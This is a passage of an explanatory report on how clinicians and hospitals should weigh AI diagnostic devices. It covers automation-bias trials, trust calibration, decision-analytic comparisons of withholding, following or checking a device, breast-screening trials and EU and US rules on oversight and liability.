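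Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the drop on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. The errors lowered scores even though the physicians were free to ignore the AI and had taken a course much longer than most hospitals could give their staff. Because every physician in the trial had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training helps.

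Explaining the AI's output to clinicians has also helped less than hoped. In an earlier randomised study, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI predictions about hospital patients. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell and that adding a visual explanation did not remove the effect. An explanation could in principle show a doctor that the AI had relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, but the doctor has to notice this and know what it implies.

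A more promising safeguard is for doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer of an AI called CORA, which cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, the physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

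There were 48 answers on which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). What they thought of the citations made a great difference:

| Physician's view of the cited sources | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
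| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |

The physicians improved mostly because they paid attention to the evidence. But most of them abandoned a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Misleading sources are probably easier to find for difficult questions.

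So answering first did not make the physicians' final decisions independent of the AI, but it did leave a record of what they thought before seeing its answer. A department can use that record to send disagreements to a third reader or another test, as in the earlier example, instead of letting the doctor who has just seen the AI's answer decide alone. In Chanda's study, that rule would have flagged all 48 cases in which the physician's first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

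Time pressure may weaken any of these safeguards. In an online experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathology experts relied more on the AI's suggestions when they had less time, although automation bias did not become more frequent. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. A hospital that buys a device to speed up reading and then shortens the time for each scan could make its doctors less able to check the device.

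### Too much trust or too little

These experiments don't establish that clinicians trust AI too much, or that the remedy is to tell them to trust it less. A doctor who gave a device exactly the weight it deserved would still follow some of its wrong outputs, because nobody can tell in advance which ones are wrong. The important question is whether the doctor gains more from the right outputs than they lose from the wrong ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which 9.1% of 5,264 AI-assisted readings went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and more readings improved than worsened.

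Doctors trust an AI too much when they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared the weight given with the weight justified for 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability that a patient had each of several chest conditions. They saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's own probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy by closeness to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

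Clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's probabilities did not, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards them. Seeing the probabilities improved performance when the AI was highly confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and worsened the performance of those who had been confident.

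Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, so the team could compare each change of opinion with the change that probability theory would require. Two mistakes best explained the results. Radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight, which the team calls *automation neglect*, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

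The likelihood ratios used earlier can show how these mistakes work. In odds,

updated odds = odds after the doctor's own reading × (the device's likelihood ratio)ᵇ

where b is 1 for a doctor who gives the device full weight and less than 1 for one who neglects it. The ratio should be the one for patients about whom the doctor has already formed the same opinion. Suppose that a doctor at the invented hospital suspects disease, which puts the patient's chance of illness at 31%. Among patients the doctor suspects, the working device flags 95% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, because the same shadows fool them both. The correct ratio for a flag is then 0.95 / 0.30, or 3.2, although the device's ratio for patients in general is still 9.

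| How the doctor combines the two | Chance of illness after a flag | Chance of illness after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 58% | 3% |
| As if independent, with full weight (b = 1) | 80% | 5% |
| As if independent, with half weight (b = 0.5) | 57% | 13% |

The half-weight doctor's two mistakes almost cancel after a flag, but when there is no flag, that doctor thinks illness is about four times as likely as it is. An instruction to trust the device less would push the doctor's 13% estimate even further from the truth. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make assistance harmful. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap, which a general warning about the device's accuracy does not correct.

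When a hospital tells its doctors to discount a doubtful device, the effect depends on how much weight they already give AI. If the invented device has a 70% chance of transferring, the correct discount lowers the likelihood ratio of a flag from 9 to 4.3, which is the same as setting b to 0.66. A doctor who habitually gives AI two thirds of the weight it deserves already applies that discount without meaning to, and will discount the device twice if the department tells everyone to be more sceptical. A doctor who accepts most of what the device produces may badly need the instruction.

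Radiologists seemed to trust the AI too much in Dratsch's mammography experiment and too little in Agarwal's. This could be because Dratsch's radiologists received a ready-made rating after ten correct ones in a row, while Agarwal's received probabilities and had no such introduction. The form of the advice probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people also gave the AI too little weight when they received recommendations without probabilities. Other trials are consistent with underuse. *AI Consilium* cites one in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

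Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's output with their own reading properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. That would favour withholding the output from doctors case by case. But the team calculated the benefit from readings done without any AI, so the doctors were not responding to a handover from one. If doctors respond to a handover as Jabbour's clinicians did, they will miss more than the calculation allows for.

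### Whether experience teaches the right discount

Doctors might learn how far to trust a device by using it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this on 200 members of the public. On each of 50 trials, participants saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out whether it was. The AI's accuracy was fixed at 50%, and the puzzles had no correct answer, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's stated confidence meant.

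| What the AI's confidence was like | Correct judgements in trials 1–10 | Correct judgements in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct an overconfident AI almost as well as they learned to use a standard one. Learning was much harder when the AI's confidence was reversed, and 44% of that group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

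Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence c, a person believes that it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how much weight they give its stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the person's surprise, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. The average participant began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so an answer with 90% confidence seemed 89% likely to be right. Suppose the answer is wrong and the person's learning rate is 0.18, a plausible value. Then b falls to 0.44 and w to 0.34, and the next answer with 90% confidence seems only 77% likely to be right.

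Clinicians seldom learn under such favourable conditions. They may wait weeks for a diagnosis, and the invented device flags only about nine patients a week when it works. Ten doctors sharing those flags equally would each need about a year to see 50 confirmed results, and the scanner or software might change in that time. The experiment also made right and wrong answers easy to tell apart, since a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly from the confidence alone.

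The reversed condition may resemble the case that worries clinicians most, in which a network assigns a very high probability to a wrong answer on an unusual scan. A doctor who has learned from hundreds of ordinary patients that high confidence means a reliable output would apply that rule to the unusual scan too, where it fails. Few doctors would see enough such patients to learn the exception.

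How well clinicians judge their own accuracy may also matter. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data from the same 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.09% alone and 90.61% with the AI. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose confidence in their own readings more closely matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. A one-standard-deviation closer match was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, which is as large as the average gain from the AI. The association was not statistically significant in some of the alternative analyses. A department could reasonably show doctors how often their own confident readings are right, as well as how often the device is right.

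### Warnings attached to a single output

Doctors who are shown an AI's uncertainty may still use it badly. Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, and when those were uncertain, they did worse than they would have done without the AI. A clear cue about how carefully to check a particular output might work better. The team behind the trial in Pakistan tested such a cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors that could have harmed a patient.

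Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since the benchmark figure is the same for right and wrong recommendations.

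The traffic light came from the average rating of three other language models from different families. Spotting errors was easier for those models than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted the errors and the models were unlikely to make the same ones. Language models often share their real errors, as described earlier, and when they do, the light would be green beside a wrong answer. Chanda's physicians gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one, and a green light could well have a similar effect.

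## What each option costs, and when each does best

Clinicians can nearly always find a reason to doubt a device if they look for one, so a hospital that withheld devices at the first doubt would hardly use them. A fair comparison therefore has to include ordinary use, in which clinicians follow the device's label and take its output at face value.

### The case for ordinary use

Clinicians working without AI miss many cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on the old scans of 115,973 women in the UK and checked which of them were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The first human reader had flagged 43.7% of those women, and the AI flagged 54.1%. Specificity was 95.2% for the reader and 94.3% for the AI. Some of the cancers may have been invisible or absent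 on the day of the scan, but the AI flagged a quarter of the women whose cancers were found between screening rounds.

Ordinary use also needs no extra readings or tests, and it can reduce the number a hospital already does. In a paper for Paragon Health Institute, Coleman argues that slow adoption can also harm later patients, because hospitals learn how a device behaves by using it and developers use those lessons to improve it. Coleman does not estimate the size of this harm. The argument is also weaker where nobody compares the device's output with the diagnosis, because the hospital then learns little about the device's errors.

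### What women gained in the Swedish trial

The best evidence of what patients lose when a hospital withholds a working device comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with an AI rather than following it blindly.

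Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's main result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They compared rates of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI was therefore no worse by the trial's standard, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher, but the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

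In breast cancer screening, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

It is hard to tell how much these gains help patients. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused symptoms. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers rather than for those still confined to the milk ducts, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain the whole gain. Comparing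 deaths in the two groups would settle the question, but Gommers and colleagues do not report them.

### How far the result carries

MASAI took place in one country with one AI system. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and found an average AUROC of 0.89, but they expect the AUROC in a new setting to be between 0.73 and 0.96. They conclude that a programme cannot rely on the average and should test the system locally.

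Other programmes found gains of a similar size but did not assign women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening in Germany detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and that Denmark's rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 after it introduced AI. The German radiologists chose whether to use the AI, and Ciurescu and colleagues point out that those who did may have differed in experience or workload from those who didn't.

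An AI device's benefit can disappear on some equipment. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial AI on three makes of machine in a Swiss programme. With the same cut-off for all three, it flagged 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on the Philips machine. A separate cut-off for the Philips machine raised that to 77.1%. The programme's radiologists had found 94.3% of the cancers on that machine, but the comparison favours them because they had found most of the cancers in the study. Although the Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers, Blum and colleagues raise the possibility of withdrawing AI from some machines, which would be selective deployment by scanner.

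A wrong cut-off can make an AI recall too many patients even if it ranks them well. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues also ran Google's system silently at two London screening services. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team reset the cut-offs, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Ciurescu and colleagues report a more extreme case in another UK programme, where the vendor's cut-off produced a recall rate of 48.3% and local calibration reduced it to 13.0%. The rate then roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography machines' software.

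NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces the start of recruitment to EDITH, another randomised trial, in about 30 UK centres. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) gives a target of 660,000 women and says the trial will measure how well each AI system works for different groups of women. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, each centre will use one randomly allocated AI tool and compare two ways of using it with standard reading. Until such trials report results, MASAI is a strong reason for a similar programme to use a similar system, but a much weaker reason for a hospital with different scanners, patients or software to do so.

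### Action thresholds and net benefit

To compare the options, a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one patient who has the disease. This number determines the *action threshold*, the probability of disease above which treating or testing does more good than harm.

Suppose the benefit of treating an ill patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one. Treating a patient who has probability p of being ill is then worthwhile if 9p is greater than 1 − p, that is, if p is above 10%. With a ratio of 19 to 1 the threshold is 5%, and with 4 to 1 it is 20%. In general, a threshold of z means that one miss counts as much as (1 − z)/z false alarms.

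*Net benefit* uses the same exchange rate to combine both kinds of error in one number. If a policy leads doctors to treat TP ill patients and FP healthy patients out of n, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × z/(1 − z)

Treating nobody scores zero. At a threshold of 10%, following the invented device scores 90/1,000 − (90/1,000)/9 = 0.080 if it works and 0.020 if it has failed. The difference is equivalent to correctly treating 60 more patients per 1,000.

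The Swiss figures show why it matters how many false alarms a programme counts as equal to one missed cancer. On the Siemens machines, with their own cut-off, the AI flagged 65 of the 74 women with cancer, and the radiologists had recalled 62 of the 74. But the AI flagged about 1,450 healthy women, while the radiologists recalled 286. Following the AI instead of the radiologists would have meant nearly 390 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found. A programme would reject that trade if it counted a missed cancer as equal to nine false alarms, but accept it if it counted one as equal to 500.

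Net benefit leaves out the time readings take and the price of the device. It also applies one exchange rate between missed illnesses and unnecessary biopsies to everyone, although patients differ in how much they fear each.

### The options compared

For the invented hospital, harm is easier to add up than benefit. A false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed patient as nine. The hospital's doctors have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so they raise fewer false alarms than the doctors in the earlier examples. Their errors are independent of the device's. As before, q is the probability that the device transfers.

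| Units of harm per 1,000 patients | Device works | Device has failed | Average if q = 0.7 | Average if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the device | 270 | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Follow the device | 180 | 720 | 342 | 234 |
| Doctor reads too, and acts if either suspects disease | 189 | 486 | 278 | 219 |
| Doctor reads too, and acts only if both do | 261 | 504 | 334 | 285 |

A doctor working alone misses 20 patients and raises 90 false alarms. If each miss counts as nine false alarms, the total is 20 × 9 + 90 = 270. Following the device gives a lower total only if q is above about 0.83, compared with about 0.67 for the less accurate doctors used earlier.

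Discounting the output correctly and combining it with the doctor's own reading does better than withholding the device once q is above about 0.73. Below that, the doctor treats the same patients as they would without the device, even though the hospital has paid for it. At q = 0.7, for example, a patient the doctor has cleared has a 2.4% chance of being ill, and a discounted flag raises it to 9.5%, just under the threshold. A patient the doctor suspects has a 47% chance, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 17%, still well above the threshold.

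Between 0.73 and 0.96, discounting the device correctly means acting if either the doctor suspects disease or the device flags it. Above 0.96, the doctor should follow the device's result even when they disagree with it.

Withholding a device that probably works therefore leads to a large loss. At q = 0.9, withholding loses 51 more units per 1,000 patients than combining the two readings, which is equivalent to missing between five and six more patients. Confirming only the device's flags does worse than withholding at this exchange rate, even though it looks cautious, because it adds the device's misses to the doctor's.

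The assumption that errors are independent favours combining the readings. If the working device found only 10 of the 20 ill patients the doctor had missed, instead of 18, the either-one rule would cost 261 units even with a device that certainly worked, hardly less than the doctor alone. Withholding is favoured by the assumption that doctors work as well as ever when they don't see the output. If an installed device abstains and doctors then miss 11 percentage points more, as they did in Jabbour's experiment, withholding costs 369 units rather than 270, which is more than following the device would cost even at q = 0.7.

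### What a test is worth

At q = 0.7, the hospital's best choice is to withhold the device, at a cost of 270 units. If the hospital knew whether the device worked on its patients, it would follow the device if it worked and withhold it if it didn't, for an average cost of 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 270 = 207 units. Knowing this is therefore worth 63 units, or seven missed patients per 1,000. No local test can be worth more than that, because none gives perfect knowledge.

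The four-week test described earlier passes a working device 96% of the time and a failed one 5% of the time. If the hospital follows the device after a pass and withholds it after a fail, the average harm falls to about 217 units for each 1,000 later patients. This saves 53 of the 63 units that perfect knowledge would save. A test helps most when the hospital is least sure what to do. At q = 0.95, perfect knowledge would save only 19 units, because the hospital would be right to use the device without testing it.

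*Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2022) applied this kind of calculation to developing prediction models. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) then applied it to testing a model on new patients. The 2023 paper's example is a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The threshold for more aggressive clot-dissolving treatment was 2%, so one missed death counted as much as 49 unnecessary treatments.

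They tested the model on 500 American patients. Its net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for giving everyone the treatment, but with so few patients the difference could have been due to chance. To see how much that mattered, they did the following:

1. They drew 500 patients at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and recalculated the net benefit of each policy. They did this 10,000 times and treated each result as one way the truth might be.
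2. They counted how often each policy won. The model won 75.9% of the time and treating everyone won 24.1%.
3. They averaged the winner's net benefit, which came to 0.0699. Always using the model averaged 0.0694. The difference, 0.0005, is the expected value of perfect information.

That is almost nothing for one patient, but Americans have more than 800,000 heart attacks a year. Nationally, the harm from the uncertainty is equivalent to failing to treat 400 patients a year who would die within 30 days, or to giving 19,600 unnecessary treatments. The uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, but the doctors should still use the model in the meantime because it has the higher expected net benefit.

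A real study has a limited number of patients, and *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* estimates what a study of a given size is worth. In a similar heart-attack example, data on 1,000 patients were worth 806 true positives when scaled to the whole United States. That is more than the 400 above, and no study can be worth more than knowing the truth, so the two calculations must have started from different evidence.

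Whether a study is worth funding depends as much on how many patients the decision affects as on how uncertain the answer is. Settling the first question would give a hospital that treats 300 heart attacks a year the equivalent of one more correctly treated patient about every seven years. The hospital probably wouldn't pay for the study for so small a gain, but the country should, because the result would apply to many more patients.

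### When a missed illness is more urgent

Urgency removes some options. An emergency doctor at night can often only follow the output, discount it or ignore it. Urgency can also make a miss more serious, and this changes how doctors should use a doubtful device:

| One miss counts as | Action threshold | Doctor alone | Best way to add the discounted output | Harm if the device works / has failed | Better than the doctor alone if q is above |
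|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 470 | Act if either suspects disease | 209 / 566 | 0.27 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 270 | Act if either suspects disease | 189 / 486 | 0.73 |
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 170 | Act only if both do | 121 / 244 | 0.60 |

If a missed illness could kill within hours and the treatment is fairly safe, even a device that has probably failed is useful for catching patients the doctor might miss. The doctor treats everyone they suspect of having the illness, and also anyone the device flags. If the illness is slow and the treatment is dangerous, the device's output is more useful for cancelling treatment than for starting it. A department that writes one instruction for both uses, such as "treat its output with caution", will give the wrong advice for one of them.

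### When a good test is cheap

An inexpensive, safe and accurate further test makes doubts about the device much less important. Suppose the burden of a perfect test, counting both its price and its risk, is a fifth that of a false alarm. If the hospital withholds the device and tests everyone the doctor suspects, the total burden is 214 units, with 180 from missed patients and 34 from tests. If it uses the device and tests only the patients on whom doctor and device disagree, the total is 65 units with a working device and 192 with a failed one. Checking disagreements is therefore better than withholding the device, whatever the value of q.

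de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, measured what such a check costs in practice. In their study in north-east Scotland, called GEMINI, two people read 10,889 mammograms as usual while an AI read them too. When only the AI wanted to recall a woman, a panel of two or three readers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. That is about 122 reviews and four unnecessary recalls for each cancer.

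Nearly two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, and the recorded times add up to at most 18 hours, or two to three times that in staff time. The team also simulated letting the AI replace the second reader when both the AI and the first reader judged a woman clear. Combined with the extra reviews, this would have reduced total readings by 19% to 31%, depending on the size of the panel, while still finding the 11 extra cancers. The saving is less certain than the count of cancers, because the simulation assumed that readers would behave as before. Some of the researchers worked for the AI's developers, although the study kept its analysis separate from them.

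GEMINI also had practical problems that a table of errors would not show. A software fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the AI could not read the images of another 1,260. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the system first, but a lack of time and the hospital's approval procedures prevented it.

### When there is no specialist

Withholding the device can be the wrong choice in a clinic where the only reader is a general doctor or nurse. Suppose that reader has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80. Without the device, the clinic has 540 units of harm per 1,000 patients, twice as many as the hospital with good specialists. At q = 0.7, following the device lowers that to 342. The specialist hospital should withhold the device at this q, but if the clinic did the same, the added harm would equal that of missing 22 more patients per 1,000.

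If nobody would read the scans without the device, withholding it leaves all 100 ill patients untreated, a harm of 900 units. Using even a failed device does less harm, 720 units, provided that someone can treat or examine the 420 patients it flags. Providing that care may be the main obstacle in a remote clinic, since each flagged patient may have to travel a long way to a hospital. The journey also makes a false alarm more harmful, which raises the action threshold.

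However, the clinic should not assume that its q is 0.7 just because the specialist hospital's is. In the example, following the device beats the clinic's own reader only if q is above one in three. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that researchers ran most of the registered trials of authorised devices at single academic centres or in well-resourced health systems, so the devices' performance in rural and poorly resourced places is largely unknown. Places that stand to gain the most from a device therefore often have little evidence that it works there.

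### Who bears the cost

Each option can harm different people, who don't always have a say in the choice. If a hospital follows a device that doesn't work, its errors harm patients while the hospital saves staff time. If the hospital withholds a device that works, the harm falls on patients whose illness the doctors miss but the device would have caught. Those patients rarely find this out, so they don't complain, and the hospital may think its caution harms no one.

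Checking the device's results adds work for staff and makes other patients wait longer for the same radiologist or scanner. Discounting the results has a less obvious drawback, which is that it relies on each doctor's judgement, so two patients with the same scan may get different treatment depending on who is on duty.

The hospital that runs a local test pays for it, but other hospitals with similar patients and scanners could use the results, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. Small hospitals have an additional reason. The four-week test needs 200 patients at any hospital, and much of its cost, such as the computer connection and data analysis, is the same everywhere. If the device stays in use for three years, a hospital with 50 eligible patients a week can apply the result to about 7,600 of them, a benefit equivalent to avoiding 45 missed patients. A hospital with ten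 a week can apply it to 1,360, equivalent to avoiding about eight. The small hospital pays more than five times as much for each missed patient it avoids.

The arithmetic supports Coleman's concern that expensive safeguards favour rich health systems. Small hospitals may still need the safeguards, because Coleman also expects them to have less in-house expertise and so to miss failures that a richer system would catch. A health system could pay for the test from a shared budget and start with the hospitals whose patients and scanners differ most from those in the published studies.

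## What law and liability ask of the clinician and the hospital

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule requiring doctors to follow an authorised device, so a clinician may withhold it, check it or give its output little weight. The pressure to choose one of these options comes mostly from the prospect of a lawsuit, in which people who already know what happened to the patient review what the device reported and what the doctor did.

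### The freedom to disregard a device in Europe

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, generally treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. *Article 14*, on human oversight, as published by the European Commission, requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can decide, "in any particular situation, not to use" it, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. That covers withholding a device from one patient and discounting its result.

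However, Article 14 is a rule about design and gives a doctor no explicit right against an employer who insists on the device. The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closer to giving one, because it requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that disciplined radiologists for overriding a device would find it hard to argue that they had the authority to oversee it.

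The Act doesn't require an independent check of a diagnosis, though it does require one for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For medical devices, Article 14 requires only that overseers can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since errors in the AI's advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

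Several duties in Article 26 apply when a device may not suit a patient. Hospitals must use a device according to its instructions, so it would be difficult to justify using an adults-only device on a child. A hospital that controls the input data must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the device's intended purpose. A department that chooses which scanners feed the device has that control, so connecting an old machine whose images the device cannot read would probably break this rule. The same reasoning does not extend to a patient's unusual anatomy, which the hospital does not control.

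Article 26 also says that if a hospital has reason to think a device may put people's health at risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the device and promptly tell the supplier and the regulator. The hospital doesn't need proof. The invented hospital would probably have sufficient reason if the device flagged 420 patients in 1,000 instead of the expected 180, but one doctor's unease about one scan probably wouldn't be enough.

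### Duties that start in 2028

These duties do not yet bind hospitals that use AI medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

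Many devices may be exempt even then. The rules cover a device already on the market before August 2028 only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged device put on the market in 2027 without any of the duties in Article 26, even though a new scanner or different patients can make that device fail.

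The rules may also change before 2028. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where medical-device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make medical-device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

Two other provisions in the Omnibus matter sooner. One requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is a softer duty than the original requirement to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The other lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. That could help a European hospital that wants to test a device separately on each ethnic group but worries that data-protection law forbids using the records.

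### Federal rules in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer may promote a device only for its intended use, but the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device on their own patients as they judge best. A paediatrician can therefore use a device intended for adults on a child, though a doctor who does so without published evidence in children will find that decision harder to defend if the child is harmed.

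Discrimination law constrains the choice more. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI devices. The rule gave hospitals until May 2025 to begin reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A device that analyses light scattered from a mole does not take race as an input, so a hospital could overlook it in that search even if the device missed more cancers on dark skin, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

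The same ban complicates selective deployment. A hospital that withheld a device from all dark-skinned patients would be treating patients differently by skin colour, and would need good evidence that the device did those patients more harm than good. It would face less legal risk if it excluded images from a particular scanner, or decided scan by scan whether to use the device, as Coleman suggests.

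Federal rules have also given clinicians some information for judging whether a tool suits their patients. Since January 2025, health-record software has had to show users certain facts about the predictive tools its developer supplies in order to keep its federal certification, including the data behind each tool, its intended use and any external tests. The requirement is more relevant to models built into record software, such as Epic's sepsis model, than to separate imaging devices. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement.

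The FDA does not regulate decision-support software as a device if, among other conditions, a clinician can review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying on the software. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on which software qualifies and became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. Hospitals may therefore buy more tools that the FDA has never reviewed. Software that analyses medical images is still regulated as a device.

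In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect when it declines. The request creates no duties, and the Joint Commission's guidance on local validation is not binding either.

### What counts as negligence

In both the United States and Germany, a patient suing for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Disputes about an AI device will usually be over the breach. Courts used to judge this mainly by customary practice, but they have moved towards asking what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances with the knowledge and resources available.

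By either measure, a doctor who doesn't use a device faces little risk of liability while most competent colleagues work without it. That risk will grow where a device becomes routine. If every NHS trust in England has a chest X-ray tool by 2029, as the government plans, a trust that switches its tool off will need a better reason than it would today, such as local evidence that the tool misreads the trust's images.

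A doctor who follows a device's advice can still be liable for a bad result if a court finds that relying on it was unreasonable. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that because malpractice law favours standard care, it could discourage doctors from using AI to personalise treatment. A doctor who accepted unusual advice from an AI would take a greater legal risk than one who ignored it.

Courts have decided few cases that could settle the matter. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* likewise describes the liability questions as largely unanswered, and notes that most malpractice suits in radiology never reach trial. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to imagine themselves as jurors. The answers are not case law, but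 when lawyers negotiate settlements, they consider what a jury would probably do.

### Mock jurors on accepting and rejecting advice

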